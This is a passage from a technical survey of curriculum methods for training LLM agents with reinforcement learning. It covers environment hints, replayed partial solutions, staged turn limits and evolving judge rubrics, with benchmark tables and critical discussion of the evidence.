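| Stages 1 to 3 | 32.00 |
| Stages 1 to 4 | 36.92 |

The reward in the direct GRPO run was already 90% progress reward and 10% format reward, so partial credit alone doesn't explain the full method's 19.5-point lead. But Lu and colleagues don't say whether that run had corrective messages. If it didn't, the lead combines the effects of the messages and the staging.

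They tested the messages separately by training without them. Learning became less stable, and accuracy on the tasks with missing details or missing tools was more than 20% lower. (It is unclear whether this is a relative difference or percentage points.)

Replacing the progress reward with pass-or-fail made little difference in stage 2. In stage 3, accuracy on those same two groups of tasks fell almost to zero. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of signal, but identical rewards across a group of attempts would not by themselves change the policy. One possible cause is their training method's penalty for moving away from a reference model, which keeps acting when the rewards provide no signal. Changes to the environment were not enough to stabilize training, which also needed this penalty to be unusually strong. Training stayed stable with a coefficient of 0.1, while 0.001 only delayed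 a collapse.

Newer models may need less of this help. LINs-lab's *T3RL*, a later implementation for Qwen3-4B, uses two stages and the progress reward, and its roadmap lists corrective messages as future work. According to Featherless' *Qwen3 4B EnvTuning Base* page, the first-stage checkpoint scored 60% on 400 unseen BFCL tasks after training on 100. The page gives no score for the model before training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

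### Does the agent come to depend on the hints?

An agent trained with helpful error messages might learn to guess, wait for the correction and try again. That strategy fails with a real booking service that returns only a vague error. Stage 4 is meant to keep the agent from learning this strategy by restoring the ordinary messages while training continues on all 400 tasks.

During stages 2 and 3, the agent practised only with hints, but the final test, like stage 4, uses ordinary messages without them. The agent's score on that test still rose from 15.5% to 32% over those two stages, so much of what it learned did not depend on having the hints.

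Stage 4 then added 4.9 points, with gains in all four groups of tasks. The agent may have been relying partly on the hints and learned to manage without them, or it may have improved because it had more training. Lu and colleagues could have tested this by continuing stage 3 for as many steps as stage 4 took and comparing the two agents on the ordinary test. They could also have measured the stage 3 agent's dependence on hints directly by testing it with and without them.

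### Environments as Scaffold: suggesting actions first, adding information later

A corrective message appears only after a mistake, but on a long task an agent may wander for many steps without making an error that triggers one. *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) instead provided help whether or not the agent had made a mistake. It compared suggested actions, such as entering the laboratory, with extra information about the state, such as that part of a circuit still has no power.

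In a pilot study on SciWorld, a text-based set of science experiments, suggestions worked better early in training and early in an attempt, while extra information became more useful later. A suggestion saves a weak agent a long search, but turning extra information into a good action takes some skill. Yuan and colleagues therefore gave suggestions near the start of each attempt for 100 training steps, then extra information later in each attempt for another 100. They provided this help with a probability of 50%. The suggestions in SciWorld came from expert solutions, so this version needs demonstrations, though the agent doesn't imitate them directly.

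They trained two Qwen3 models with three reinforcement-learning algorithms (GRPO and two variants) and tested them without help. On BFCL, they trained on the file-system and vehicle tools and tested on trading and travel, a harder test of transfer than Lu and colleagues' split. The table gives the change in score compared with training in the standard environment, averaged over the three algorithms:

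| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +5.2 | +4.7 |
| BFCL, base | +6.7 | +4.3 |
| BFCL, long context | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| BFCL, missing tool | +7.7 | −1.0 |
| BFCL, missing detail | −4.0 | +2.7 |

The overall gain was 2.8 points. Yuan and colleagues tested every five steps and reported each run's best result. This inflates the scores in both environments, as it did in Tencent's experiment.

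The smaller model got worse at requests with a missing detail, which may be a sign that it had come to depend on guidance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that constant guidance makes an agent too ready to act when it should ask a question. The effect is not general, since the larger model improved on the same tasks. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, corrective messages helped with missing details. This may be because an error message gives the agent a reason to stop and reconsider, while a suggested action encourages it to proceed.

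Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the agent had absorbed the extra information. They asked it to predict whether a tool would return its ordinary output or a version that added the current file path. Over training, the agent gave increasing probability to the version with the path, even in the standard environment. They take this as evidence of learning, but it also means the agent increasingly expects information it won't receive in use. The agent's scores without help are better evidence that the training was useful.

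Every rollout in a group also has to receive the same help. When some rollouts received hints that others did not, training became erratic. GRPO can then reinforce the agent's choices in a rollout that scored higher because of a hint.

Both models failed every attempt on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps that CoEvolve used, even with help. Hints can make occasional successes more frequent, but these hints were too weak to produce a first success.

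### EnvHarness: wrapping an environment around an agent's weaknesses

People have to design the hints for each environment in both of these methods. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, had a language model design the changes for a particular agent and task. Its changes take effect in a layer of software between the agent and an existing environment, whose own code stays the same. The layer can contain three kinds of component, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with a household task of putting a clean mug on a desk:

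- A *Stage* changes the starting point. It can hide the mug in a drawer, or clean it in advance so that the agent practises only the last steps.
- A *Contract* changes the available actions, the rules or what the agent sees. It can cut the description of the room to two sentences, or add feedback after an error.
- A *Chain* joins two tasks, and the agent succeeds only if it completes both.

A system called EnvRigger chooses Stages and Contracts. It runs the agent, reads the successful and failed attempts, writes a diagnosis and writes components to address it. For example, if the agent submits code without testing it, EnvRigger can write a Contract that rejects submissions until the agent has run the tests. EnvRigger then runs the agent again in the changed environment and rejects or revises any change that makes the task trivial or impossible.

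The environment's original verifier still checks the outcome. This avoids GenEnv's problem of wrong reference answers, because the language model never writes the answer. If one of the new attempts succeeds, that also proves the altered task is possible.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, once in the original environments and once in the altered ones, and tested both agents on the same unseen tasks:

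| Test | Original environments | EnvHarness |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar types of task | 81.4 | 87.9 |
| ALFWorld, new types of task | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| WebShop, average score | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| WebShop, success rate | 66.0 | 67.4 |

The score rose 6.5 points on familiar types of household task but fell slightly on new types. Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs for this experiment, so the smaller differences may be noise.

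Their headline gain of 9 points comes from a different method that never updates the model's weights. A language model extracts written advice, called skills, from the agent's attempts, and the agent consults these skills on later tasks. On new types of ALFWorld task, the agent's success rate was 70.4% with skills from altered environments and 61.4% with skills from the originals. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the rates were 52.6% and 49.9%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

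The same method provides the best evidence for continuing to adapt the environment. Huang and colleagues made new software environments in batches of 50, designing each for the skills the agent had at that point. Training on 300 of these environments raised the agent's success rate from 47.7% to 54.8%. The rate reached 52.1% with the same number of original environments, and 50.4% with environments from SWE-smith, which generates software tasks without regard to the agent.

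Chains are the component most relevant to long tasks, but EnvRigger can't yet design them, so Huang and colleagues paired software tasks at random. Skills from these pairs cut the average number of steps on SWE-bench Verified from 53.6 to 42.0, with a success rate of 49.6%. Combining them with skills from Stages and Contracts raised the success rate to 54.3%, with an average of 43.1 steps. These tests all used single tasks, so they show that practice on joined tasks can make an agent more efficient, but not whether the agent can complete longer tasks.

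## Starting near the end of a task and working backwards

The hints that Yuan and colleagues added to AppWorld never produced a first success. A stronger form of help is to complete most of the task for the agent and let it practise the rest, as an EnvHarness Stage does when it cleans the mug in advance. In *Where to Start, How to Move*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) turned this into a curriculum by replaying the first part of a known solution, letting the agent finish the task, and moving the starting point as the agent improved.

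### Replaying part of a solution

Before each attempt, a program resets the environment and carries out the opening steps of a successful reference solution. These steps change the environment, and the agent sees them and their results in its conversation history. The agent then takes over without seeing the rest of the solution. It earns a reward of 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 if not, and the training update applies only to what the agent wrote. In the final tests, the agent starts every task from the beginning.

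Kim and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 100 of BFCL's base tasks and compared two sets of handoff points. Turn-level handoffs come just before one of the user's requests. Call-level handoffs can also come between two tool calls within a request, for example after the agent has looked up a recipient but before it transfers the money. The 100 tasks have 366 turn-level handoff points and 557 call-level ones.

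### The threshold rule on one task

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the nearest airport, book a flight, look up the price of insurance, buy it, and send the itinerary to a colleague. Training begins just before the last request, so at first the agent only has to send the itinerary. It makes 16 attempts from the same point. If 12 or more succeed, the next group starts one request earlier. If none or only one succeeds, the next group starts one request later. Otherwise the starting point stays the same. Training on this task might go as follows:

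| Group | The agent takes over at | Successes out of 16 | Next starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the itinerary | 16 | Earlier |
| 2 | Buy the insurance | 9 | Same |
| 3 | Buy the insurance | 13 | Earlier |
| 4 | Look up the price | 1 | Later |
| 5 | Buy the insurance | 14 | Earlier |
| 6 | Look up the price | 6 | Same |

The first group teaches GRPO nothing, but its result still moves the starting point.

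Because the rule judges the agent on a single group of 16, the agent can move to an earlier start by luck. An agent with a true pass rate of 50% has a 4% chance of moving, and one with a pass rate of 75% has a 63% chance. A lucky move does less harm here than in RLVE or Tencent's scheduler, which never make the task easier again. If the agent's pass rate at the new starting point is only 5%, the rule has an 81% chance of reversing the move after the next group.

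### The bandit rule

The threshold rule moves the starting point earlier in small steps, and only once the success rate is high. Kim and colleagues also tried a rule that can jump to any starting point and tries to pick one from which some attempts are likely to succeed and others to fail. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

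For each task and starting point, the program counts past successes and failures. It then draws a pass rate p at random from the values that those counts make plausible (formally, from a Beta distribution with a uniform prior). Starting points with few attempts produce widely varying draws, so the program sometimes chooses them and learns more about them. This is Thompson sampling, which Koyluoglu used to choose mathematics problems. The program scores each draw by the chance that a group of 16 attempts would be mixed, and picks the earliest starting point whose score is within 0.1 of the highest. One time in ten, it instead picks a starting point with the fewest attempts. Here are some invented draws for the travel task:

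| The agent takes over at | Drawn pass rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Find the airport (the beginning) | 2% | 28% |
| Book the flight | 6% | 63% |
| Look up the price | 20% | 97% |
| Buy the insurance | 55% | almost 100% |
| Send the itinerary | 95% | 56% |

The rule selects the price lookup as the starting point. Buying the insurance scores slightly higher, but the price lookup is within 0.1 of it and leaves more of the task to practise. Any pass rate between about 13% and 87% gives a score above 0.9, so when some starting point scores close to 1, the rule allows an earlier one at which the agent succeeds only about one time in seven.

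### Results on familiar tasks

This table gives the average success rate over three tries at each of 100 base tasks that were not used for training:

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 23.7 | 38.0 |
| GRPO | 22.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| DAPO | 19.7 | 42.0 | 58.7 |
| Turn-level threshold, first start at the beginning | 22.0 | 53.7 | 55.0 |
| Turn-level threshold, first start near the end | 24.3 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
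| Turn-level bandit | 23.0 | 57.7 | 53.0 |
| Call-level threshold | 23.3 | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| Call-level random choice | 29.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| Call-level bandit | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

Starting near the end beat starting at the beginning by 1.3 to 4.0 points when both used the same threshold rule. More attempts at the whole task help little if they all fail too. DAPO, which discards groups whose rollouts all get the same reward and samples new ones from the original start, did worse than GRPO on the two smaller models when both used the same number of rollouts.

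Having more starting points did not by itself raise scores. The threshold rule scored lower with call-level handoffs than with turn-level ones at every model size. But the call-level bandit scored highest at every size, beating GRPO by 7.7, 5.7 and 8.7 points.

A control that chose call-level starting points at random helps to explain this lead. Random choice accounted for 6.7 of the 7.7 points gained at 1.7B, but for less than half of the gain with the larger models. Much of the benefit therefore came from practising different parts of a task, however they were chosen. The bandit added another 1.0 point at 1.7B, and 3.3 and 4.7 points with the larger models. These differences amount to about one to five of the 100 tasks, and Kim and colleagues trained each model only once with each method.

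### Untrained categories and AppWorld

The control did less well on BFCL's other three categories (missing details, missing tools and long outputs). None of the models had trained on these. The table shows the average over the three categories:

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.7 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| Turn-level threshold, first start near the end | 14.8 | 34.7 | 46.1 |
| Call-level random choice | 19.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 |
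| Call-level bandit | 19.8 | 42.7 | 49.7 |

The bandit stayed 2.4 to 4.1 points ahead of GRPO. At 4B, random choice and the turn-level threshold both did worse than GRPO, although both had beaten it on the base tasks. This is the best evidence that the bandit's choices matter.

On AppWorld, Kim and colleagues tested only the call-level threshold rule, with the 8B model. The rule's average success rate was 47.2% on the normal test, against 43.1% for GRPO, and 22.3% against 20.9% on the harder test. The guided run also took about 21% less computing time, because the agent had less of each task to complete. Plain GRPO already worked well here, so the results don't show that a later start can rescue training that would otherwise fail completely.

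Guided starts reduced the share of wasted groups, meaning those in which every attempt failed. In the 8B runs on BFCL, this share fell from 43% to 23% over training under GRPO, from 26% to 13% under the turn-level threshold, and from 33% to 12% under the call-level bandit. Some of that difference is automatic, since finishing a task is easier than doing all of it, so the evidence that the agent learned more comes from the tests that start at the beginning of the task.

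### A higher average with less consistent results

At 8B, the agent trained with GRPO solved 54.0% of the base tasks in at least one of three tries and 52.0% on average, a gap of 2.0 points. For the agent trained with the call-level bandit, these figures were 73.0% and 60.7%, a gap of 12.3 points. The bandit-trained agent could solve many more tasks, but it was also inconsistent on more of them.

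Kim and colleagues do not report how many tasks the agents solved in all three tries, but their figures set limits on it. Under GRPO, the 54 tasks that the 8B agent solved at least once gave 156 successes in 162 tries. The six failures must have fallen on between three and six tasks, so the agent solved between 48 and 51 tasks every time. The same calculation for the other runs gives these ranges:

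| Model | GRPO | Turn-level threshold, first start near the end | Call-level bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0–16 | 1–18 | 10–25 |
| 4B | 45–52 | 51–54 | 54–58 |
| 8B | 48–51 | 55–58 | 36–54 |

At 4B, the bandit's agent was more reliable than GRPO's on this test, but at 8B it is unclear which of the two was more reliable. The turn-level threshold produced the most reliable of the three 8B agents, although the bandit's agent had a higher average. So a developer who needs a task to succeed every time might choose a different rule than a developer who wants the highest average.

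The wider gap at 8B may not be a general effect of the bandit. Under the bandit, the gap on base tasks shrank slightly for the smaller models, from 11.7 to 10.0 points at 1.7B and from 4.7 to 3.0 at 4B. On the untrained categories, the 8B gap was already 13.0 points under GRPO and rose only to 15.0 under the bandit. GRPO's 2.0-point gap on base tasks at 8B may therefore be unusually small. The three repeated tests measure only how much one trained agent's results vary, and another training run with the same method might produce a different gap.

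If the wider gap is real, further GRPO training from the start of each task could still make the agent more consistent, as it could for the imaginary Agent A. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

### What the reference solutions contribute

The guided runs used a working solution to every training task, which the GRPO runs lacked. A developer with such solutions could also fine-tune the model on them before using GRPO. Kim and colleagues did not test this, so their results show that reference solutions are useful, but not that replaying them is the best way to use them. For tasks without solutions, they suggest having another model generate some and checking them in the environment, which would require more computation.

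Replay also has to recreate the same state every time. This is possible in a simulated booking system, but on a live travel site the seat in the reference solution may already be gone.

Huawei Cloud's *AgentOmnia* (2026) combines replay with imitation to train a 30-billion-parameter model. The agent first attempts each task from the beginning. If all eight attempts fail, the program replays about the first 20% of the reference solution and lets the agent try again, replaying more each time until the agent succeeds or reaches a retry limit. As the agent improves, the program shortens the replayed part. The agent also learns to imitate that part, so it gets some training on the opening steps even when it doesn't carry them out itself. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 22.86% to 41.69%, but this includes the effect of fine-tuning on 53,000 examples, so it is weak evidence of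 how well the replay method works. *Save, Load and Learn* (Li, Wang and He, 2026) describes another rollback curriculum for very difficult long tasks.

### Depth Before Breadth: leaving the reference path

An agent that always starts from a reference solution practises mainly in situations that the solution leads to. In use, its own choices will lead it into other situations. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with a second stage of training.

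In the first stage, the agent starts near the end of a reference solution, and the starting point moves three steps earlier whenever the agent's success rate reaches a threshold (60% on ALFWorld and 78% on WebShop). The second stage starts once the agent can reliably complete most training tasks from the beginning. The agent then always starts from the beginning and chooses its own opening steps. Du and colleagues gradually increase the number of these steps so that the agent practises finishing the task from a wider range of situations.

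They also changed how GRPO assigns credit. The agent generates eight openings from each starting point. It then makes two attempts to finish the task from each distinct situation these openings reach. Suppose four openings book a cheap flight to Vienna and four book an expensive one. Both attempts succeed after the cheap flight, but only one of the two attempts after the expensive flight finds a hotel within the remaining budget.

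| Opening | Share of attempts that finish the task | Advantage for the opening | Advantages for the two attempts to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight | 100% | +0.25 | 0 and 0 |
| Expensive flight | 50% | −0.25 | +1 and −1 |

The advantage for an opening is its success share minus the average over all eight openings, which is 75% here. The advantage for an attempt to finish is its reward minus the reward of the other attempt from the same situation. The agent learns that the cheap flight was the better choice, and it also learns how best to finish the trip after choosing the expensive one. Ordinary GRPO would reward choosing the expensive flight whenever the trip succeeded. The estimated success shares are rough, though, because there are only two attempts from each situation.

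Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table compares their success rates with those of GRPO and two other methods. GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state in different rollouts, and Zhang and Yang (2026), in *CRPS*, also worked backwards through successful attempts:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
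| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| CRPS | 83.0 | 86.0 | 61.0 | 74.0 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| Depth Before Breadth | 90.1 | 96.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |

Du and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so differences in training setup may explain part of the lead. They repeated the evaluation three times but used a single trained model. The ALFWorld test covered only familiar types of task.

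The paper's own runs on WebShop with the smaller model give a closer comparison. Working backwards alone reached 68.8%. Adding the second stage raised this to 74.7%, and the new way of assigning credit raised it to 80.2%. Working backwards also narrowed what the agent tried, and practice from the beginning in the second stage widened it again. Late in the first stage, eight openings led to an average of 2.2 distinct situations, and in 46% of groups all eight led to the same one. Early in the second stage, the average rose to 6.7.

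The method still needs reference solutions and an environment that can restart from the middle of a task. If the agent never finishes the task from any situation it reaches, all the advantages are zero, as in GRPO.

### AgentGym-RL: allowing longer attempts in stages

A developer without reference solutions can shorten the attempts instead. In *AgentGym-RL*, first released in 2025, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) always started the agent at the beginning of the task but limited how many turns it could take, and raised the limit in stages. For the Deep Search task, the limit was 5 turns at first, 8 from training step 200 and 10 from step 300. They set this schedule in advance, so it did not respond to the agent's success rate.

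They chose this approach after trying constant limits on Deep Search. With a limit of 10 turns, the agent improved quickly at first, but then began to repeat itself and training collapsed. With a limit of 5, training was stable but the agent stopped improving earlier. The staged limit avoided both problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B in all five environments:

| Environment | Before training | Constant limit | Staged limit |
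|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Search | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning added about 30 points on average, and the staged limit added about 4 more. Some of these gains amount to very few tasks, since WebArena, for example, had only 50 test tasks and a gain of 4 points there is two tasks. The Deep Search comparison also gave the staged agent an advantage, because the test allowed 10 turns, which that agent had practised, while the other had trained with a limit of 5. In the other four environments, the constant limit equalled the highest staged limit, so those results are better evidence for the schedule itself.

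The exact schedule mattered little, as seven versions scored between 36.8% and 39.1% on Deep Search, all above the 34.0% from the constant limit. The benefit was larger with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms on SciWorld, where the staged limit raised the score from 10.8% to 25.7% and from 13.6% to 26.1%. Like Kim and colleagues' paper, *AgentGym-RL* reports how often an agent succeeds in at least one of several tries, but not how often it succeeds in all of them.

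If training begins with a limit of five turns, every attempt at a task that needs eight turns fails, and the agent can learn only from shorter tasks. Starting near the end of a long task lets the agent practise part of it as soon as training begins, but this requires an existing solution to the task.

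## DR Tulu and RARE: changing the success criteria during training

A curriculum that works backwards changes where the agent starts a booking task, but the final check is still whether the database contains the right entries. No such check exists for a research report. If a user asks whether the train or the plane from Lisbon to Vienna is better for the climate, two good reports can rely on different studies and share almost no sentences. A program can confirm that the cited pages exist, but not that the comparison is fair or that nothing important is missing. Developers therefore give a judge a rubric for each question, and some revise the rubric as the agent improves.

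### From a rubric to a reward

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. They first released the work in November 2025 and presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. Their reward for a report is mainly a weighted rubric score:

score = Σ (weight × verdict) / (sum of the positive weights)

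The judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Strengths have positive weights and flaws have negative ones, so a report with every strength and no flaws scores 1, and one with many flaws can score below 0.

The content of the criteria affects how much the model improves. Shao and colleagues trained the same model for 500 steps with each of three kinds of fixed rubric. A single general rubric, covering qualities such as thoroughness and coherence, barely changed the average score on four benchmarks (from 54.7 to 54.8). Criteria that a language model wrote for each question raised the average to 55.6 when it wrote them from memory and to 56.7 when it searched the web first. Without a search, it mostly wrote vague criteria, for example that a report should discuss benchmarks, which an agent can satisfy with a passing mention or an invented fact. Only 22% of the criteria written from memory named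 something specific that the report should include, compared with 56% of those written after a search.

Specific criteria can also stop being useful. If every report in a group gets the same verdict on a criterion, the agent learns nothing from it, just as it learns nothing from a uniform group. Such a criterion is saturated if every current answer fully satisfies it. In experiments in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group, including criteria that every answer failed.

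### How DR Tulu adds and drops criteria

DR Tulu's rubric for a question has a permanent part and a changing part:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for the question, and a language model turns the results into persistent criteria. These stay in the rubric throughout. (About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 questions came with a ready-made rubric, which took the place of this step.)
2. During training, the agent writes eight reports on the question, each after its own searches.
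3. GPT-4.1 compares the eight reports and their search results with the current rubric and proposes new criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths or facts that the rubric does not yet cover. Negative criteria describe flaws, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate.
4. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges every report on all the criteria, and GRPO updates the agent.
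5. The program calculates the standard deviation of the verdicts on each added criterion. It drops those with a standard deviation of zero and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing the highest. These form the buffer for the next time the agent gets this question.

The comparison in step 3 gives the rubric writer information that no single rollout had. If one of the eight searches finds an important study, the rubric writer can make that study a criterion for all eight reports.

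In this invented example, four reports answer the question about trains and planes. The second criterion is left over from an earlier step, and GPT-4.1 has just proposed the third.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B | Report C | Report D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares emissions per passenger (persistent) | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mentions that the rail trip needs several trains | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
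| Copies long passages from its sources | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **Score** | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| **Advantage** | | +1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −1.34 | |

The criterion about copying makes report B's advantage negative. Without it, reports A and B would both have an advantage of +1, and training would reinforce the copying in B. After the update, the program drops the criterion about several trains and keeps the one about copying. It would keep the persistent criterion even if that criterion's standard deviation were zero.

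The standard deviation of yes-or-no verdicts is highest, at 0.5, when half the reports meet a criterion, and falls to 0.33 when only one in eight does. When the buffer is full, the program therefore tends to keep criteria that about half the reports meet over one that rewards a rare discovery, even if the discovery matters more. The program also drops an added criterion that no report meets, although the agent may still have to learn to meet it.

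Shao and colleagues illustrated the value of negative criteria by training a model on a single request to write a survey of a field of AI research. The initial rubric required only that the survey mention the field's first paper. Some answers contained Python code instead of a survey. The evolving rubric soon included criteria against irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer than under the fixed rubric. A one-line rubric is easy to improve on, but the example shows the kind of flaw that rubric writers are unlikely to anticipate.

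### How much the changing criteria contributed

The agent first learned from about 16,000 worked examples and then trained with reinforcement learning for 4,000 steps:

| Benchmark | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 68.5 | 75.7 |
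| DeepResearchBench (general research) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| Average | 53.9 | 65.6 |

The gain of 11.7 points is evidence for the whole training method, not for evolving rubrics alone. The gain was largest on ScholarQA-CS2, where most of it came from better citations. Citation precision rose by 25.2 points and recall by 20.0, while coverage of the benchmark's rubric rose by 11.0. The agent also earned a separate reward for citations during part of the training. Shao and colleagues found that a branch of the run without this reward did about as well, but they later restored the reward because citation quality was falling.

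The evidence that changing the criteria helps comes from a run that used only the initial, search-based criteria. Its average score on three of the benchmarks was up to 2 points lower than with evolving criteria, and the gap widened during training. The effect is modest, and a good fixed rubric would probably have produced most of the improvement. But we would expect the gap to widen if fixed criteria gradually stopped distinguishing the agent's better reports from its worse ones.

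Whether changing the criteria improves scores also depends on which model writes the new ones. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, compared fixed and evolving rubrics on medical, scientific and creative writing tasks, with three training runs for each method. When an untrained model of the same size as the policy wrote the new criteria, the average over five benchmarks hardly changed (53.19 against 52.90 for an 8B policy, and 59.07 against 59.05 for a 14B one). On the two medical benchmarks, they also had GPT-4.1 write the criteria, following DR Tulu's approach. The 8B policy's score on HealthBench rose from 38.89 with fixed rubrics to 42.25, but its score on the other benchmark stayed level (52.95 and 52.92).

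DR Tulu also tested a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, as both the writer of the criteria and the judge. With it, 1,000 steps of training raised the average score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the GPT models. This run does not isolate the effect of the new criteria, because there was no matching run with a fixed rubric.

### RARE: replacing only saturated criteria

DR Tulu's buffer can push out a criterion that still separates answers when five others separate them more. In October 2026, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, proposed a more conservative rule that changes only saturated criteria. The two rules treat a criterion as follows:

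| Current answers | DR Tulu, for an added criterion | RARE |
|---|---|---|
| All fully satisfy it | Drop | May replace |
| None satisfies it | Drop | Keep |
| Some do better on it than others | Keep if among the five with the greatest variation | Keep |

Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write scripts for animated and live-action videos. The model writes each script in a single response without using tools, so the results are about open-ended writing, not agents.

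For each request, the model writes eight scripts and a judge scores them on three to eight criteria. If any criteria are saturated, GPT-5.4 replaces up to three of them with new ones based on differences between the scripts that the remaining criteria don't measure. The judge then scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria before GRPO updates the model. Each new criterion is worth the same number of points as the one it replaces, so the balance between the old and new parts of the rubric stays the same.

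In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story earned full marks for including everything the user had requested. The replacement criterion was whether the story explained its supernatural events. One script kept full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues tested rubrics for individual requests and rubrics shared by all scripts of one video type. They scored the final scripts on 12 fixed metrics that were not part of the training reward. These are averages over three video types and, for the trained models, four training runs:

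| Training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.66 |
| **One rubric per request** | |
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted | 70.37 |
| RARE, with new criteria about strengths | 73.96 |
| RARE, with both kinds of new criteria | 74.63 |
| RARE, with new criteria about flaws | 75.80 |
| **One rubric per video type** | |
| Fixed | 72.81 |
| Meta Policy Optimization, adapted | 71.61 |
| RARE | 73.89 |

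The best version of RARE beat the matching fixed rubric by 3.82 points, with similar gains for all three video types. As in DR Tulu, most of the improvement came from training with a fixed rubric, which added 8.32 points. Criteria about flaws may have worked best because they separated tied scripts more often, in 78.2% of replacements compared with 67.5% for criteria about strengths.

The same method gave smaller gains on two general writing tests, with one training run each. The score rose from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 on WritingBench and from 4.15 to 4.26 out of 5 on BiGGen Bench.

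### Two branches from one checkpoint

Two complete training runs can differ for many reasons. To isolate the effect of a revision, Tian and colleagues saved the model just before the first change to a shared rubric and continued training from that point twice, once with the old rubric and once with the revised one. Both branches started with the same weights and optimizer state and saw the same requests in the same order. Averaged over the three video types, the branch with the revised rubric was 0.12 points ahead after 5 steps and 0.79 points ahead after 20.

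This is good evidence that a revision can improve later training. However, the branching test covered only one revision for each video type, and only for shared rubrics. The 3.82-point gain came from rubrics for individual requests, which Tian and colleagues did not test this way.

### Why two evolving methods lost to fixed rubrics

The adapted version of DR Tulu's method scored 1.61 points below the fixed rubrics for individual requests. Meta Policy Optimization, an earlier method that revises a shared rubric, scored 1.20 points below its fixed counterpart. Changing the criteria can therefore lower scores, even when a strong model writes the new ones.

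The comparison may be unfair to DR Tulu. Script writing involves no search, so the new criteria could not draw on newly found facts. The model also saw each request only twice, so the buffer could carry criteria forward just once. In the original work, the agent went through its questions more than 14 times.

Another possible cause is that the new criteria reduced the weight of the original ones. The adapted method could score a script on up to five criteria from the buffer and five new ones, in addition to the three to eight in the initial rubric, whereas RARE never increases the total number of criteria. Tian and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

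The risk with RARE is that the model stops doing what the old criteria required. To check, Tian and colleagues generated new scripts at the end of training and scored them on criteria that RARE had replaced. About 90% of the scripts still earned full marks on all the replaced criteria for their request. Some of the failures probably existed before the criteria were replaced, since a model that satisfies a criterion 90% of the time will satisfy it in all eight scripts 43% of the time. The new criteria still distinguished between the scripts in 43% of cases.

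### When a criterion separates answers by chance

Both methods assume that differences in the scores reflect differences in quality, but they can also come from an inconsistent judge. *RAR^2* (2026) makes this precise for pass-or-fail verdicts. Let q be the probability that the judge passes a particular answer on a criterion. Then

variance of the verdicts = variance of q across answers + average of q(1 − q)

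The variance of q measures stable differences between the answers. The average of q(1 − q) measures how often the judge would contradict itself on the same answer. Here are three invented criteria for a group of eight reports:

| Criterion | Stable differences | Judge noise | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is insightful", which the judge passes at random half the time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives emissions per passenger, which four reports clearly do | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
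| Cites a key study, which one report clearly does | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

If the judge gives each report one verdict, variation alone doesn't distinguish the random criterion from the one about emissions. The random criterion produces at least one pass and one failure in 99% of groups, so DR Tulu's rule would rarely drop it for lack of variation. The random criterion would also rank above the criterion about the key study in 93% of groups.

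RARE has a related weakness. Its rule would almost never make the random criterion eligible for replacement, because all eight answers pass that criterion in only one of every 256 groups.

*RAR^2* addresses this by having the judge assess every answer several times. On the random criterion, each report's average verdict moves towards 0.5, so the apparent differences shrink. On the criterion about emissions, the averages stay at 0 and 1. The drawback is that four verdicts per answer require four times as much judging.

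### When the difference is real but irrelevant

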